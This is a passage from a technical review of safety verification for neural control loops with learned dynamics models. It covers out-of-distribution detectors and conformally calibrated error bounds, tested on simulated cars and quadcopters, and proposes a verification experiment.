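A detector can also miss a change in the plant when the inputs still look familiar. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery area where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in its training data. Disagreement among the predictors stayed low there, and filters that relied on it or on other indirect signals let the car collide. Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the observed one. When the error grows, the filter considers a wider range of possible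 next states and acts on the worst of them. In the slippery area, it steered the car away in time.

Their statistical guarantee limits the share of steps at which the prediction error exceeds the filter's allowance. The limit includes a term that shrinks as the number of steps grows. If the target share is 10% and the adaptation rate is 0.05, this term is 0.19 after 100 steps but 1.9 after ten, so the guarantee gives no useful limit for a ten-step run. The guarantee also requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs, which it won't if the calibration runs contain no slippery area. Like the lander's dynamics-model detector, the filter needs the observed next state, so it could serve only as a monitor.

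### Bounding the error instead of scoring familiarity

Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, let a plant temporarily leave the region covered by the training data but make the planner allow for larger model errors there. They train a second network to estimate the size and direction of the dynamics model's error at each state and input. Conformal calibration then scales this estimate into an ellipsoid around the predicted next state. The planner computes how these errors could accumulate under its feedback controller and keeps the resulting tube of trajectories away from obstacles.

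Each calibration point has weight ρᵈ, where d is its distance from the planned state and ρ is at most 1, so closer points count more. The planned state itself has weight 1. The team spread a total error rate of 10% over 15 steps, or 1/150 per step. At that rate, the bound is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least 149. When the planned state is far from the data, this requires either a great many calibration points or a ρ close to 1, and a higher ρ gives more influence to points that may not be relevant.

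The guarantee is statistical. With at least a stated probability, every error over the horizon stays within its ellipsoid, and the real system therefore avoids the obstacles. The stated probability depends on two assumptions:

- The calibration data are independent of the planned trajectory.
- The distribution of the scaled error changes gradually, by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance.

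A patch of ice with a sharp edge would break the second assumption, and nobody could detect this from a log that contains no ice. The software also departs from the theory by adding new observations during the run, which can break the independence, and by omitting the error from linearizing the dynamics, which the team found to be small. Replanning weakens the guarantee further because the error rates of successive plans add up. At 1/150 per plan, the guaranteed probability reaches zero after 150 plans, even if both assumptions hold.

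In one test, a simulated car had to cross a region without training data. An ordinary planner failed in two of ten runs, a version of the method with equal error bounds in all directions failed in one, and the full method failed in none. Ten runs each are too few to establish a difference between the ordinary planner and the full method. If the two were equally reliable and failed twice in 20 runs, both failures would be the ordinary planner's about 24% of the time. The difference was larger for a quadcopter with 12 state variables, where the full method succeeded in eight of ten runs and the ordinary planner in four. One of the full method's two failures was a numerical problem that caused no collision.

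In another test, the car started outside its training region. The model's errors lay outside the ellipsoids at first but moved inside as new observations arrived. The bound was therefore wrong when relevant data was scarcest, although the car still reached its goal reliably.

A detector removes unfamiliar trajectories from the query, whereas a wide error bound keeps them and makes the proof harder. With an error bound, missing data is therefore more likely to make the result inconclusive than to leave a gap in what the proof covers. The encoding can also stay linear. If a ReLU network outputs an error limit for each state variable, the query only has to require that the next state lies within those limits of f's prediction. As with any allowance for model error, the drawback is that every step adds free variables.

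The two approaches could work together. The detector would restrict the query to states where calibration data exist, and an error bound calibrated on accepted points would cover the remaining error. This would provide statistical evidence that f is accurate, but only for typical accepted inputs.

### The missing experiment

The literature still lacks an experiment that verifies a small neural closed loop with a detector at every step, on a plant whose true equations the experimenters know but hide from the dynamics model. Dutta and colleagues' benchmark loops would be a good starting point because they already combine ReLU controllers with plant networks trained on simulated data. The experiment would require training an autoencoder and an additive flow on the same data, adding each to the verification query, and running current solvers for horizons from one step to ten or more.

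Besides solving time with and without the detector, the experimenters should report the share of starting states whose trajectories the detector accepts to the end. They should also replay every counterexample on the true equations to see how many are real, and simulate many accepted trajectories on those equations to look for crashes that the proof missed. Repeating these measurements at several detector thresholds would show whether any threshold removes most false violations without removing most of the starting set.

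A cell-by-cell analysis like that of Katz and colleagues would probably be an easier first step. For the cart, each cell's query would contain one copy of the controller, the dynamics model and the autoencoder, with 128 ReLUs in total, regardless of the horizon. If the detector rejects every state in a cell, the analysis would remove the links that lead out of the cell but still check whether the cell itself is safe. The time steps would need to be long enough for the cart to cross a good part of a cell in each one. Otherwise, the rounding that made the taxi analysis fail at 100 decisions per second would cause the same problem here.
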